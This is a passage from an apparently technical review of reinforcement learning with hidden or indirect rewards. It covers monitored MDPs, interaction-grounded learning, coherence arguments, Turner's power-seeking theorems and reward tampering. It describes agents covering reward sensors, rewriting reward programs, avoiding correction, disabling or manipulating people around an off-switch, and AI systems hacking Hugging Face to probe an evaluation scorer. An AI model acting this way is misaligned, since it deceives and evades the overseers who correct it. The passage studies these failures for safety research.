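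In an MDP, an agent can also avoid unnecessary queries by ignoring rewards that can't affect its choices. One of Krueger and colleagues' test environments is a long corridor that forks at the end. The agent walks down the corridor whatever it decides, so only the rewards in the two branches are worth querying. Methods that estimated the value of each piece of information did better there. In a plain chain of ten states they queried too much, and with a query cost of 10, never querying did remarkably well. Krueger and colleagues don't regard these small experiments as a rigorous evaluation. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) connects the problem to *Bayes-adaptive MDPs*, which treat the agent's beliefs as part of the state. Querying the reward is then an ordinary action that changes the state.

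### Monitored Markov decision processes

A fixed penalty for observing the reward doesn't capture cases where the supervisor is in another room or a sensor takes several steps to switch on. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) represents whatever reveals the reward as a second MDP, called the *monitor*, with its own states, actions and rewards. On each step the agent chooses one action for the environment and one for the monitor, then sees either the true environment reward or a blank. It has to maximise the sum of the environment and monitor rewards, including environment rewards it doesn't see.

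The obvious shortcuts fail, as an experiment in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* illustrates. A robot waters eight plants on a 10 × 10 grid. It earns 1 for watering a dry plant, loses 1 for watering a wet one, and loses 0.2 for spilling water on the floor. It can ask to see its reward on any step for a fee of 0.2. The experiment compares three ways of handling blanks, with ten runs each:

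| Treatment of a hidden reward | What the robot learned |
|---|---|
| Count it as 0 | To ask on every step |
| Discard the step | To ask whenever it waters a plant |
| Fill it in from a learned model of the reward | To water the plants and stop asking |

If a robot counts unseen rewards as 0, it values watering a dry plant at 0.8 when it asks to see the reward and at 0 when it doesn't. It therefore keeps asking, which reduces its total reward, even though it would earn the reward for watering anyway. A learned model of the reward removes this error. For small problems, Parisi and colleagues prove that an agent with such a model converges to an optimal policy if it can see every reward at least some of the time and keeps trying every action in every state.

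Getting an agent to try everything is harder when it doesn't always see its reward. In the button example from *Beyond Optimism*, the agent can collect a large coin or a nearer small one, but it doesn't see the reward until it has pressed a button. Before then, an optimistic agent assigns both coins the same high value, so it takes the nearer one. Without seeing the reward, it doesn't revise its estimate, and it makes the same choice every time. In an ordinary MDP, the agent sees the reward and soon lowers an estimate that is too high.

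### Rewards that stay hidden

If some rewards are never visible, the agent may be unable to identify the best policy. Parisi and colleagues call a monitored MDP *solvable* if at least one policy is optimal for every reward function that fits what the agent could observe. Otherwise it is *unsolvable*, and if any policy could be best, it is *hopeless*. Kosoy excludes such cases by requiring the reward to be measurable. Kazemipour and colleagues allow them but give the agent a weaker goal, which is to find the policy that would be best if every permanently hidden reward had its lowest possible value, as in their example of the three paths.

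An agent can't tell at first whether a reward is permanently hidden or just hard to see. If it assumes the worst too early, it stops looking. The algorithm of Kazemipour and colleagues therefore alternates between two kinds of episode. In *optimise* episodes, the agent assumes the worst about rewards it has never seen and is optimistic about everything else it is unsure of. In *observe* episodes, it ignores the task and tries to see new rewards. If it has tried an action $N$ times without seeing the reward, it takes the chance of seeing it next time to be as high as

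$$1 - e^{-b/N},$$

where $b$ sets how persistent it is. With $b = 5$, this is 0.99 after one failure, 0.10 after 50 and 0.01 after 500, so the agent gradually gives up. In practice, the number of observe episodes grows with the logarithm of the total. If the logarithm is natural, 1,000 episodes include about seven of them.

Kazemipour and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best worst-case value on all but about

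$$\frac{|S|\,|A|\,H}{\varepsilon^3(1-\gamma)^5\rho}$$

steps, leaving out constants and logarithms, including the dependence on $\delta$. Here $H$ is the maximum length of an episode and $\rho$ is the smallest non-zero probability of seeing a reward. If the monitor works 5% of the time instead of always, the bound is 20 times as large. They also show that this dependence on $\rho$ is essentially unavoidable. The other factors are far too large to predict actual learning times. At $\gamma = 0.99$, which they use in their experiments, $1/(1-\gamma)^5$ alone is 10 billion.

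In the main experiment, an agent crosses a grid towards a treasure worth 1, with gold bars worth 0.1 elsewhere. A snake gives a reward of −10, as does each of several cells whose reward the agent can never see. A button turns on a monitor that gives −0.2 per step. Over 30 runs, the new algorithm learned to avoid the cells with unseen rewards and reach the treasure, even when the monitor worked only 5% of the time. It took about 30% fewer steps when given a model of the monitor in advance. The earlier algorithm from *Beyond Optimism* kept visiting the cells with unseen rewards. The new algorithm did better than the earlier one on 43 of 48 benchmark problems and about equally well on the other five.

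The comparison on the grid favours pessimism because the hidden cells have the lowest possible reward. Kazemipour and colleagues also note that the earlier algorithm starts with random guesses about rewards, and would also converge on unsolvable problems if it started with pessimistic ones. So its failure in the hidden cells comes more from its starting guesses than from how it explores. The benchmarks are better evidence that the new algorithm learns faster, although the researchers tuned its settings by hand for each environment.

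### Carrying rewards over to unmonitored places

An agent can guess hidden rewards from similar ones it has seen, instead of assuming the worst. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2026) tests this by monitoring only the left half of the plant room. The problem is formally unsolvable because the robot never sees whether watering is good or bad on the right. But the robot predicts rewards with a neural network that takes in what it sees around it. It watered plants on both sides and earned nearly the same reward on each.

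The robot's success is consistent with the definition of unsolvable, because it depended on the plants on the right needing the same care as those on the left, which nothing the robot observed could confirm. In the next experiment, the two halves needed different care, because the right half also had cacti and watering one reduced the reward by 1. The cacti looked different from the other plants, but the robot watered them at a similar rate.

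To make the robot more careful, the researchers trained 500 networks on the same visible rewards from different random starting points. The networks' predictions tend to be similar for familiar plants and to differ for new ones. A *1-of-10* policy is trained by repeatedly drawing ten networks and improving the policy under the one that predicts the lowest reward for it, while a *5-of-10* policy uses the average of the lowest five. This time the robot could see what happened when it watered cacti, but the unmonitored half also contained unfamiliar types of plant.

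Without the extra caution, the robot watered one unfamiliar type about four times per episode, as often as ordinary plants. The 5-of-10 and 1-of-10 policies cut this rate to about a fifth, while watering ordinary plants 16% to 30% more often. The original rate is very uncertain, though, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 8 waterings. The robot hardly ever watered the other unfamiliar types, even without the extra caution. A cautious robot also neglects an unfamiliar plant that does need water, so this method moderates Kazemipour and colleagues' pessimism but doesn't remove this drawback.

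### Inferring the reward from feedback

All these agents see their true reward at least sometimes, or know how to score an experiment that measures it. In *interaction-grounded learning*, the agent has to learn the scoring rule too. Xie, Langford and colleagues introduced this setting in *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (2021), with the example of a prosthetic arm that adapts to its user. In each round, the agent sees a context $x$, such as the user's control signals, chooses an action $a$, and receives feedback $y$, such as the user's muscle tension. The agent never sees the reward $r$, which in the simplest case is 1 for the right movement and 0 for a wrong one.

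The key assumption is that once $r$ is fixed, the feedback doesn't depend on the context or the action. The user reacts in the same way to every right movement and in the same way to every wrong one. Let $\psi(y)$ be any score for the feedback, and let $\psi_1$ and $\psi_0$ be its averages after right and wrong movements. If a policy is right with probability $v$, its average score is

$$\psi_0 + v\,(\psi_1 - \psi_0).$$

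If right movements score higher on average, the policy with the highest average score also chooses the right movement most often. Suppose the user relaxes after 80% of right movements and 20% of wrong ones, and the agent scores 1 for "relaxed" and 0 otherwise. A policy that chooses the right movement 90% of the time scores 0.74 on average, while choosing at random from ten movements, one of which is right, scores 0.26.

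However, the agent doesn't know that "relaxed" is the good sign. If it scored 1 for "tense", it would prefer to be wrong. It can find the right score by comparing each policy with one that it knows to be poor, such as choosing at random, and looking for the policy and score with the largest gap. If "relaxed" scores 1, a perfect policy beats random choice by $0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.54$, whereas if "tense" scores 1, a policy that is always wrong beats it by only $0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.06$. The correct score gives the larger gap because random choice is much closer to the worst policy than to the best.

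This fails if the feedback also reveals the action. Suppose the muscle sensor picks up the arm's own movement. The agent could then assign a reward of 1 whenever the sensor shows movement three, and always make movement three. Its gap over random choice would be $1 - 0.1 = 0.9$, higher than the correct solution's 0.54, even though the arm's movement would not depend on what the user wanted.

*Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback* (Xie, Saran and colleagues, 2022) handles this case with a weaker assumption. The feedback may depend on the action in any way, but given the action and the reward, it must not depend on the context. The agent can then study each movement separately. Every time it makes movement three, the sensor picks up the arm in the same way, so any systematic difference in the feedback between contexts must come from whether the movement was right. The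 agent learns a separate score for each action and must work out which reaction to each one indicates success. If every movement is wrong in most contexts, the rarer reaction indicates success.

The weaker assumption can still fail. If the user is more relaxed when sitting, and the control signals show whether they are sitting, the feedback depends directly on the context. The agent could then mistake sitting for success and learn to make movement three whenever the user sits down.

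## How the form of the reward bears on goal-directed behaviour

A prosthetic arm that treats sitting as success behaves as if it had a goal, though not the same goal as its user. But finding a reward that fits an agent's behaviour is poor evidence that the agent has a goal if every possible behaviour fits some reward. Whether every behaviour does so depends on what the reward can be a function of.

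### A utility function for every policy

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2018 essay that people were concluding too much from *coherence arguments*, which show how an agent loses out if its choices conflict. If an agent prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry, and a cherry to an apple, it might pay a penny for each improvement. Starting with an apple, it would swap for a cherry, then a banana, then an apple, and end up with what it started with, three cents poorer. An agent that satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms avoids such losses and acts as if it maximised the expected value of a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a score. Some readers concluded that a highly capable agent must therefore pursue goals, steering the world towards particular outcomes and gathering resources on the way.

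Shah replied that this doesn't follow, because every policy maximises some utility function. Take any deterministic policy $\pi$ and score each action $a$ after each history $h$ like this:

$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(h) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An agent that follows $\pi$ forever scores 1 on every step, for a discounted total of 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$. An agent that departs from $\pi$ after even one history it can reach scores less. The reward function therefore makes $\pi$ strictly best, even if $\pi$ makes a robot twitch constantly or always choose the action whose name starts with "A".

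The construction needs a small change if episodes can end. Suppose $\pi$ switches the robot off on the third step. A robot that waits instead loses one point, but it may then be able to follow $\pi$ for a hundred more steps and score higher overall. Scoring 0 on every step after the first departure from $\pi$ fixes this, as a commenter on Shah's essay pointed out. A policy that chooses at random can't be the only best one, but a constant utility function makes it as good as any other.

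*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reduces Shah's argument to two premises: any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. It accepts the logic but holds that he misses an important connection between the axioms and goals. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) also finds him broadly correct but considers the issue more complex than he allows.

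Much of the complexity concerns what counts as an outcome. If outcomes are pieces of fruit, the agent above paid three cents for nothing. If they are whole histories, then "apple, cherry, banana, apple" is a different outcome from "apple throughout", and the agent may have wanted the variety. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, compares this to buying a flight to Paris and then a flight home. The traveller wanted the trip, so the airline hasn't exploited a contradiction in the traveller's preferences.

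The axioms still constrain an agent's choices. Shah presents von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem as a way to describe choices compactly. Ten outcomes give 45 pairs to choose between, but a single ranking of the ten outcomes describes all of a consistent agent's choices. Including gambles makes the number of choices infinite, and ten numbers still describe them all. But the axioms don't restrict what those ten numbers are, so any restriction has to come from outside the axioms.

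### What a state reward rules out

Kosoy proposes one such restriction, to instrumental reward functions. She considers them a better model of goal-directed behaviour because they depend only on the state of the environment. Semi-instrumental rewards can reproduce Shah's function, so *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* concludes that they can't separate intelligent from unintelligent behaviour without further assumptions. In a review of Shah's essay, Kosoy agreed that his claim was true in general but thought it was less empty for instrumental rewards. She doesn't prove how much less, but a small example gives some idea.

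Three states, A, B and C, form a ring. The action "go" moves the agent from A to B, B to C, or C to A, and "stay" leaves it where it is. The agent always sees which state it is in. If the reward is 1 for each "go" and 0 for each "stay", circling forever gives a discounted return of 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$. Every "stay" lowers the return, so circling is strictly best.

Now let the reward depend only on the state, and let $m$ be the highest of the three rewards. An agent in the best state can earn $m/(1-\gamma)$ by staying there, and no policy does better. If it circles instead, it earns

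$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} \times \frac{m + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2}{1+\gamma+\gamma^2},$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards of the next two states. The second fraction is a weighted average that includes all three rewards, so it equals $m$ only if all three are equal. Circling is therefore optimal only if the reward is constant around the ring. With rewards of 1 in B, 0.5 in C and 0 in A, for example, staying in B is worth 10 and circling from B is worth about 5.4.

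This covers every instrumental reward on the ring, because the environment responds in only three different ways. The reward for "go" isn't instrumental, since the ring responds identically to an agent that has just arrived in B and one that has been waiting there. The result holds because a state reward can't reward moving for its own sake. The equal-effects test doesn't explain it, because "go" and "stay" have different effects.

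Even with this restriction, a reward can make most policies on the ring uniquely optimal. An agent that always does the same thing in the same state has eight possible policies there. "Always go" and "always stay" are optimal only if the reward is constant. Staying everywhere, for example, is best only if each state's reward is at least as high as the next one's, which on a ring makes them all equal. Each of the other six policies is the only optimal policy for some state reward. Rewards of 1 in A, 0.95 in B and 0 in C make it best to stay in A or B and to leave C. On a ring of ten states, 1,022 of the 1,024 policies can be made uniquely optimal in this way. The designer gives a very low reward to each state the agent should leave. If the agent should stay in each of several neighbouring states, the designer makes their rewards decrease in the direction of travel.

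The effect is greater on policies with memory. Suppose an agent leaves A on its first visit and stays there on its second. If this is optimal for a state reward, then leaving and staying must be equally good in A, so staying on the first visit would also be optimal. With Shah's function, the agent's policy can be the only optimal policy, because the reward can depend on which visit it is.

Kosoy's condition, that a policy be optimal for some instrumental reward, also needs either to exclude constant rewards or to require that the policy be strictly better than the alternatives. A constant reward is a valid instrumental reward function and makes every policy optimal, including circling, so without one of these changes every policy meets the condition.

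Leaving actions out of the utility function is also not enough if the function can still depend on past observations. In a known deterministic world, a deterministic policy produces exactly one sequence of observations. Assigning a utility of 1 to that sequence and 0 to every other makes the policy optimal without referring to any action. On the ring, assigning 1 only to the sequence A, B, C, A, B, C and so on makes circling the only optimal behaviour.

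A utility function on observations can favour fewer policies when the agent doesn't know how the world works. Suppose the agent starts in state A and has a left and a right button. One means "go" and the other "stay", with even odds on which is which. If the agent always presses left, it is equally likely to circle or to stay in A. Always pressing right produces the same two observation sequences with the same probabilities, so no utility function on observations can favour one policy over the other. A utility function on actions can do so by rewarding the left button.

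### Counting the goals that favour staying on

Even if every policy is optimal for some reward, most rewards may favour the same few steps. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that many different goals favour the same intermediate steps, such as staying in operation or acquiring resources. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out to formalise this claim in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. In later essays, Alexander Turner worked out how the claim depends on whether goals can refer to actions.

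A three-step example shows his method. On the first step, an agent presses "on" or "off", and on each of the next two steps, it presses 0 or 1. If it chose "on", a screen shows the digit it just pressed. If it chose "off", the screen stays blank whatever it presses.

"Off" leaves one possible observation history, and "on" leaves four. Suppose the agent ranks these five histories at random. Each has a 1 in 5 chance of being at the top, so the agent prefers "on" with probability 4/5. But if its utility function can also depend on its actions, "off" leaves four possibilities too, because pressing 0 twice in front of a blank screen is now different from pressing 1 twice. The probability falls to 1/2. A reward that depends only on the final screen gives a result in between:

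| What the agent ranks | Possibilities after "off" | Possibilities after "on" | Share of rankings that favour "on" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation histories | 1 | 4 | 4/5 |
| Final screens | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Action-observation histories | 4 | 4 | 1/2 |

Turner's argument starts from any utility function and shuffles its scores among the histories, so it doesn't need the rankings to be random. If the five observation histories have different scores, 96 of the 120 ways to arrange those scores favour "on". With action-observation histories, one can swap the score of each history after "on" with the score of a history after "off". Every utility function that favours "on" then has a partner that favours "off", so the two kinds are equally common. The five observation histories can't be paired this way, because four follow "on" and only one follows "off".

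The difference grows with the number of steps. After 50 steps with the same buttons, "on" leaves $2^{49}$ observation histories possible, and only about one ranking in 560 trillion favours "off". There are still three final screens, so the share of final-screen rewards that favour "on" stays at 2/3. Turner concludes that instrumental convergence is strong for utility functions on observation histories, moderate for rewards on states, and absent for utility functions on action-observation histories in a deterministic world. In the last case, the best policy for a randomly chosen utility function looks like random twitching, as in Shah's example.

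Here, instrumental rewards belong with rewards on states. As the bodyguard example showed, all states after shutdown are a single instrumental state with a single reward, no matter how long the agent would otherwise have run.

A commenter on Turner's work described a chess experiment in which something similar happens. The program scored positions at random, yet versions that searched more moves ahead consistently beat versions that searched fewer. The deeper versions tended to choose moves that left their own pieces more legal moves. The best of many random scores is usually higher than the best of a few. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best score averages 2/3 for two positions and 0.95 for twenty. The comment gives no figures for the experiment, so it is more an illustration than a test.

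### What the theorems require

Turner and colleagues measure how much a state helps with goals in general. They draw a reward for each state independently from the same distribution $X$, with values between 0 and 1, and average the optimal value over all such draws:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\Big(\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)\big] - \mathbb{E}[X]\Big).$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the value of $s$ under the best policy for reward $R$. The formula subtracts the average reward of the current state, which the agent gets whatever it does, and rescales the rest to lie between 0 and 1.

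Suppose $X$ is uniform. If the agent has no influence over what happens next, its POWER is 1/2, the lowest possible value. If it can move immediately to either of two states and stay there, its POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random rewards. If it must wait one step before choosing among three such states, its POWER is $\tfrac12(1-\gamma) + \tfrac34\gamma$. This is 0.725 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 0.625 at $\gamma = 0.5$, so an impatient agent has more POWER with two immediate options than with three delayed ones.

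The paper gives two conditions under which gaining POWER is also more likely to be optimal. The first is that an action gives the agent strictly more control over the future. Roughly, the options available after that action include a relabelled copy of those available after the alternative. The second applies when $\gamma$ is close to 1, where optimal policies tend to lead towards states from which the agent can reach more of the long-run patterns it could settle into.

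Outside these conditions, the link does not always hold. Turner and colleagues give an example, with a discount rate of 0.12 and a distribution that makes high rewards more common, in which about 91% of the reward functions favour a route with no further choices over a route with one further choice. A critic later found another case, where most reward functions lead the agent to leave the state with the highest POWER immediately. Turner agreed that the paper's introduction had described the first condition too loosely, and a revised version emphasised the symmetries an environment must have.

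These results concern optimal policies in finite environments whose state the agent can see. The 2019 theorems also assume that each state's reward is an independent draw. The revised version relaxes that assumption with the shuffling argument, which Turner later extended to any agent that chooses among finitely many lotteries to maximise expected utility. He notes that the theorems don't directly show that agents will seek money or social influence.

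Shuffling rewards freely among states is unrealistic, because designers don't write a separate reward for each of a trillion states. They usually reward a few features, such as points in a game. In Turner's example, going left on a grid leads only to a triangle, and going right leads to a circle or a star. If the reward assigns a weight to each shape, at least two thirds of the ways to shuffle the weights favour going right.

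Other features do not give this result. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of the agent's coordinates, and the agent can end up at $(-1,-1)$ by going left or at $(1,1)$ by going right. If both weights are negative, the agent goes left, and it still goes left if the weights are swapped. In general, the counting argument works only if, whenever a plausible reward favours the option with fewer possibilities, its shuffled versions are plausible too. Turner gives the example of an agent in the strategy game *StarCraft II* that is rewarded for the resources it has at the end. The agent has a reason to survive and collect any resource with a positive weight, but if all the weights are negative, it learns to throw its resources away. Predictions about such agents therefore depend on which weights designers would choose.

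The three-step example is also sensitive to the form of the reward. If the reward can depend only on whether the final screen is lit, there are just two values to shuffle, and the share of orderings that favour "on" falls to 1/2.

A preference for simple goals can also weaken the argument from counting goals. Under such a preference, each extra bit in a goal's description halves its weight. One simple goal that favours "off" has four counterparts that favour "on", each made by swapping the blank history with one of the other four. Specifying which swap to make takes two bits. If each counterpart needs those two extra bits, it has a quarter of the original's weight, so the four together only equal the original. Some counterparts may have shorter descriptions of their own, so convergence may remain, but having many more goals on one side isn't enough to establish it.

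Turner has since become much more critical of the approach. In a note added in 2023, he stood by the narrow technical claims but called the work practically irrelevant to alignment, because real policies aren't optimal and a reward function is not the same as an agent's goal. Follow-up work moved away from optimal policies.

### The unread blog

Every count above depends on which situations count as different states. Suppose a student writes a blog, which nobody reads, listing every button the agent presses, even after "off". If the state includes the blog, "off" leads to four possible final states instead of one. "On" also leads to four, so the share of state rewards that favour "on" drops from 2/3 to 1/2, even though the blog affects nothing else.

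A critic made this objection to Turner using an automatic log of the agent's actions, and added that a state doesn't need a deliberate log. In a deterministic world whose laws also run backwards, the past can be worked out from a complete description of the present, except where two actions have exactly the same effect. A detailed enough model of the real world might therefore contain a record of the agent's actions by accident, and the theorems would then give no reason to expect convergence.

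Turner replied that an agent's sensors and actions, together with the way the world works, determine its MDP, so the description of the state isn't arbitrary. Most rewards would favour getting caught if the screen on which a ghost catches Pac-Man stood for an astronomical number of different states, but anyone can check the program's inputs and see that it doesn't. Another commenter objected that the designer still has to choose the sensors and actions. Turner agreed, but regarded the choice as a fact about the agent that one can predict or look up.

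He also pointed out that adding a log changes the set of goals. Most random rewards on the larger state depend on what the log contains, whereas rewards carried over from the original state do not depend on it and favour "on" as often as before. An ordinary recording device, such as a security camera, also doesn't keep recording the choices of an agent that no longer exists. The critic answered that one could instead put the agent's body in a sealed box, where it would go on making choices that affect nothing outside.

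Turner and the critic agree about the arithmetic but disagree about which goals to count, as their discussion of a sales chatbot shows. In the example, each text the chatbot writes appears in the world as if by magic, and nothing can ever stop it from writing more. The critic argued that a chatbot rewarded for customers' payments might still write a text that leads to the takeover of most of the world's computers. Turner replied that this could be true of that reward without being true of most rewards, because nothing in the imagined world can increase or reduce the chatbot's options. The critic wanted to give more weight to goals that people would plausibly give an AI. That is reasonable, but it requires evidence about the goals people choose, which counting possible states can't provide.

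Under Kosoy's definition, the blog matters only if the agent could see some effect of it. If the agent can't, the four states after "off" are one instrumental state with one reward. But the definition doesn't determine how likely each reward is, so it isn't enough to turn the counts into forecasts.

### Goals that depend on what would have happened

Restricting rewards to states or observations can also exclude goals people want. A commenter on Turner's work gave the example of an AI that keeps humans in control of it. Whether they are in control depends on what would happen if they tried to correct the AI, even if they never try. Two worlds can have the same sequence of states even though the AI would have obeyed in one and resisted in the other. The commenter therefore considered utility functions on states and observation histories too narrow, but thought those on action-observation histories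 were too broad.

Turner suggested a partial substitute, a utility function that is 0 if the agent has ever disabled its off-switch and otherwise depends on the last state. It gives the agent a reason to leave the switch alone, but Turner called it a hack because it forbids the bad action directly and doesn't assess who is in control. An agent could also do equally well under it by manipulating people into never using the switch. The commenter also considered utility functions on whole policies, which can express what the agent would have done, but these are again broad enough to fit any behaviour.

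Instrumental reward functions are somewhat less narrow than rewards on a list of observed states. They can depend on whether a switch would cut the power if the agent pressed it, even if the agent never presses it. But an instrumental state doesn't include the agent's policy, so the reward is the same for an agent that would obey a person's request and one that would refuse, unless something in the environment already reflects the difference.

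### Why an agent would care about outcomes

If the form of the goal matters this much, an argument that capable agents will seek power has to include a reason to expect one form over another. Shah expects people to build some goal-directed systems because they will want them, but this is a claim about people and does not follow from the axioms. In their exchange about his essay, Kosoy argued instead that a system able to make sophisticated long-term plans in the physical world is goal-directed almost by definition. Shah offered Google Maps as a counterexample, since it plans routes without trying to acquire anything. Kosoy answered that Google Maps works only within the model it is given, whereas a system that builds its own detailed model of the world would learn that resources are useful.

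Another argument is that a physical agent must follow some fairly simple rule, because a policy that responds arbitrarily to every history needs an enormous look-up table. With two possible observations per step, there are about $2 \times 10^{90}$ observation histories of length 300, more than the usual estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Shah accepted the broader point but noted that a robot can twitch at random without any table. Requiring simplicity rules out most of the policies his function can fit, but some of the remaining policies have no goal.

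Grace looks for a reason to expect goal-directed behaviour in coherence. She accepts that any behaviour is consistent with some utility function, but points out that an agent can be inconsistent by its own standards. Her example is an assistant program that buys a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes at $7, and then accepts a $1 discount to use the gym only in the evening, so that it ends up paying $6 for evenings alone. An observer could invent a utility function that makes this sequence ideal. But if the program actually has preferences about money and gym access, and weighs them differently each time, then it or its maker has a reason to correct the inconsistency.

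Grace expects such corrections to make agents more goal-directed on average. An agent that sometimes trades ten blue balls for a red one and sometimes fifteen will probably settle on about twelve, and waste less. It is unlikely to come to value one elaborate sequence of trades for its own sake. She doesn't claim to know how strong this pressure is, and notes that humans are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years. A more basic problem, raised in a reply to her essay, is that nobody has explained what it means for a real agent to be a coherent maximiser of expected utility.

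Her argument works best for agents that already care about things like money. She grants that an agent that always values red balls more on Tuesdays faces no internal pressure to change, because it is consistent. The same is true of an agent that wants only to twitch. Coherence can make an agent pursue its existing goals about outcomes more effectively, but it doesn't explain why the agent has goals of that kind.

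In 2026, commenters under Shah's essay returned to the possibility that training explains goal-directed behaviour. One argued that his objection doesn't account for how the original argument applies in practice. A training environment that grades later outcomes gives low grades to strategies that run in circles, so it would eliminate preferences for particular histories. Natural selection has done much the same to animals. The commenter cited AI systems' hack of the company Hugging Face as evidence, arguing that systems with arbitrary preferences about each local decision would have been too incoherent to carry it out.

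A reply divided the argument into two parts. The first is that the agent cares about outcomes for some reason, and the second is that if it does, a sufficiently competent version of it will tend to seek power. On this reading, Shah showed only that the argument needs the first part. The reply agreed that training can make an agent care about outcomes, and noted that companies already train models on whether their answers pass an automatic check. It predicted that future powerful AIs would care almost exclusively about outcomes, but stressed that no theorem guarantees this and described the gap as important for anyone trying to build a safe system.

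The ring shows that training on outcomes eliminates unnecessary movement in some cases but not others. If every step in B earns 1 and every other step earns 0, an agent that circles earns about a third as much as one that stays in B, so training will favour staying. Now suppose the agent starts in A, acts four times, and gets a grade of 1 if it finishes in B. It gets the same grade whether it goes once and then stays, or goes four times and arrives in B after a full extra lap. Training favours removing the lap only if extra movement is penalised or makes the agent less likely to finish in B.

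The Hugging Face hack is better evidence that trained agents can pursue an outcome effectively than that they care about little besides outcomes. Many different goals could have led to the same hack, and one incident isn't enough to tell which goals the agents had, or whether the reward itself was one of them.

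## How indirect reward signals shape what trained agents pursue

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in August 2026 that the agents in the Hugging Face incident seemed to act mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. An agent can come to pursue a scorer by predicting its reward and planning to increase it, or by acting on habits that past rewards strengthened, without considering reward.

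### Planning to raise an observed reward

Suppose the kitchen robot gets a reward of 1 whenever its sensor reads "clean", and plans ahead to maximise its total discounted reward, with $\gamma = 0.9$. If it vacuums constantly, the floor stays clean, but the sensor is wrong one time in ten, so the expected total is 9. If it puts a tea towel over the sensor, every reading is "clean" and the total is 10. The robot therefore covers the sensor, knowing that the readings will no longer depend on whether the floor is clean.

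Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse such plans with *causal influence diagrams*. These show the agent's actions, the reward and the variables between them as points joined by arrows. An action can affect the reward only along a path of arrows, and the kitchen has two such paths:

$$A_1 \to S_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$$

$$A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$$

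Here $A_1$ is the robot's action, $S_2$ the condition of the floor one step later, $\Theta_2$ the condition of the sensor, $O_2$ the reading and $R_2$ the reward. The designer wants the robot to use the first path, but the robot's objective doesn't favour it over the second. Everitt and colleagues say that the robot may have an *instrumental goal* to change the sensor, in the everyday sense of a means to more reward. Such a goal is possible only if the diagram has a path from the action through the sensor to the reward, but the path doesn't prove that the robot has the goal.

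In an example from Everitt and colleagues, an agent on a grid earns reward for each diamond it sees in a goal area. One square adds a fake diamond to its view, like a small picture taped to a camera lens. The agent earns the most reward by filling its view with fakes and then walking to the goal area. Everitt and colleagues note that this incentive is weaker if the agent and the reward function share a sensor, because the agent may need accurate readings to plan. Sharing a sensor doesn't help in the kitchen example, because the robot needs no further information once the towel is on.

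An agent might also change the program that calculates its reward. In another version of the grid, the program mistakenly rewards rocks, and a user corrects it if the agent passes by. An ordinary planning agent changes the program to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both. To remove the incentive to change the program, the agent can judge every plan by its current reward program. Such an agent may still avoid the user, because a correction would make it stop collecting rocks later. If it ignores this effect on its later choices, it neither seeks nor avoids the correction.

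### Rewarding what the agent believes

To address sensor tampering, Everitt and colleagues consider Bill Hibbard's 2012 proposal to calculate the reward from the agent's belief about the state instead of from the observation. A robot that has covered its sensor with a towel remembers doing so, so a "clean" reading doesn't change its belief about the state.

Suppose the reward is the probability that the robot assigns to a clean floor. Starting from a clean floor, constant vacuuming is worth 10 with or without the towel. Covering the sensor and resting is worth only 4.7, because the robot expects crumbs to appear with probability 0.1 on each step. If its model of the kitchen is correct, then under any plan

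$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(\text{clean} \mid \text{evidence})\big] = P(\text{clean}).$$

Tampering can change what the robot will learn, but it can't raise the average of what the robot expects to believe. This is the averaged reward from the discussion of instrumental states, and it still can't reflect anything the agent has no evidence about.

The argument depends on the reward being proportional to the probability. Suppose the robot instead earns 1 whenever it is at least 95% sure that the floor is clean, and it is now 96% sure. If it takes a reading, it has a 0.87 probability of seeing "clean" and keeping the reward, but a "dirty" reading would lower its confidence to 73% and lose it the reward. If it leaves the towel on the sensor, it stays at 96% and is certain to get the reward. Rewarding confidence in this way therefore gives the robot a new reason to cover the sensor, which is to avoid a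 "dirty" reading.

Everitt and colleagues assume that the reward program stays fixed and that the agent's model of the world affects its surroundings only through the agent's actions. They also assume that the agent judges future beliefs by its present model and plans as if that model would choose all its later actions. Otherwise, the agent may resist changes to the model. One model might store 90% confidence in a clean floor as $(0.9, 0.1)$, and its replacement might store it as $(0.1, 0.9)$. A reward program that reads the first number would then favour a dirty floor.

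The reward program must also interpret the beliefs correctly, or the agent can look for beliefs that the program misinterprets. The observations must sometimes reveal whether the agent has done its task. A model that only has to predict observations doesn't need to represent anything that never affects them, so belief-based rewards don't help when the task depends on something unobservable, such as the Flying Spaghetti Monster.

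A reward on the whole history can also avoid the problem, because the designer can use Shah's construction to reward only a deterministic policy that reliably does the task. On the grid with fake diamonds, the designer would reward stepping up, stepping right and stopping. Everitt and colleagues concede that this is rarely useful, since a designer who knows the right policy could program it directly.

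### Rigging the experiment

Kosoy's instrumental reward functions remove the incentive for some kinds of tampering. For example, a robot gains nothing by covering its sensor with a towel if the experiment that defines the reward includes pulling off any loose towel before looking.

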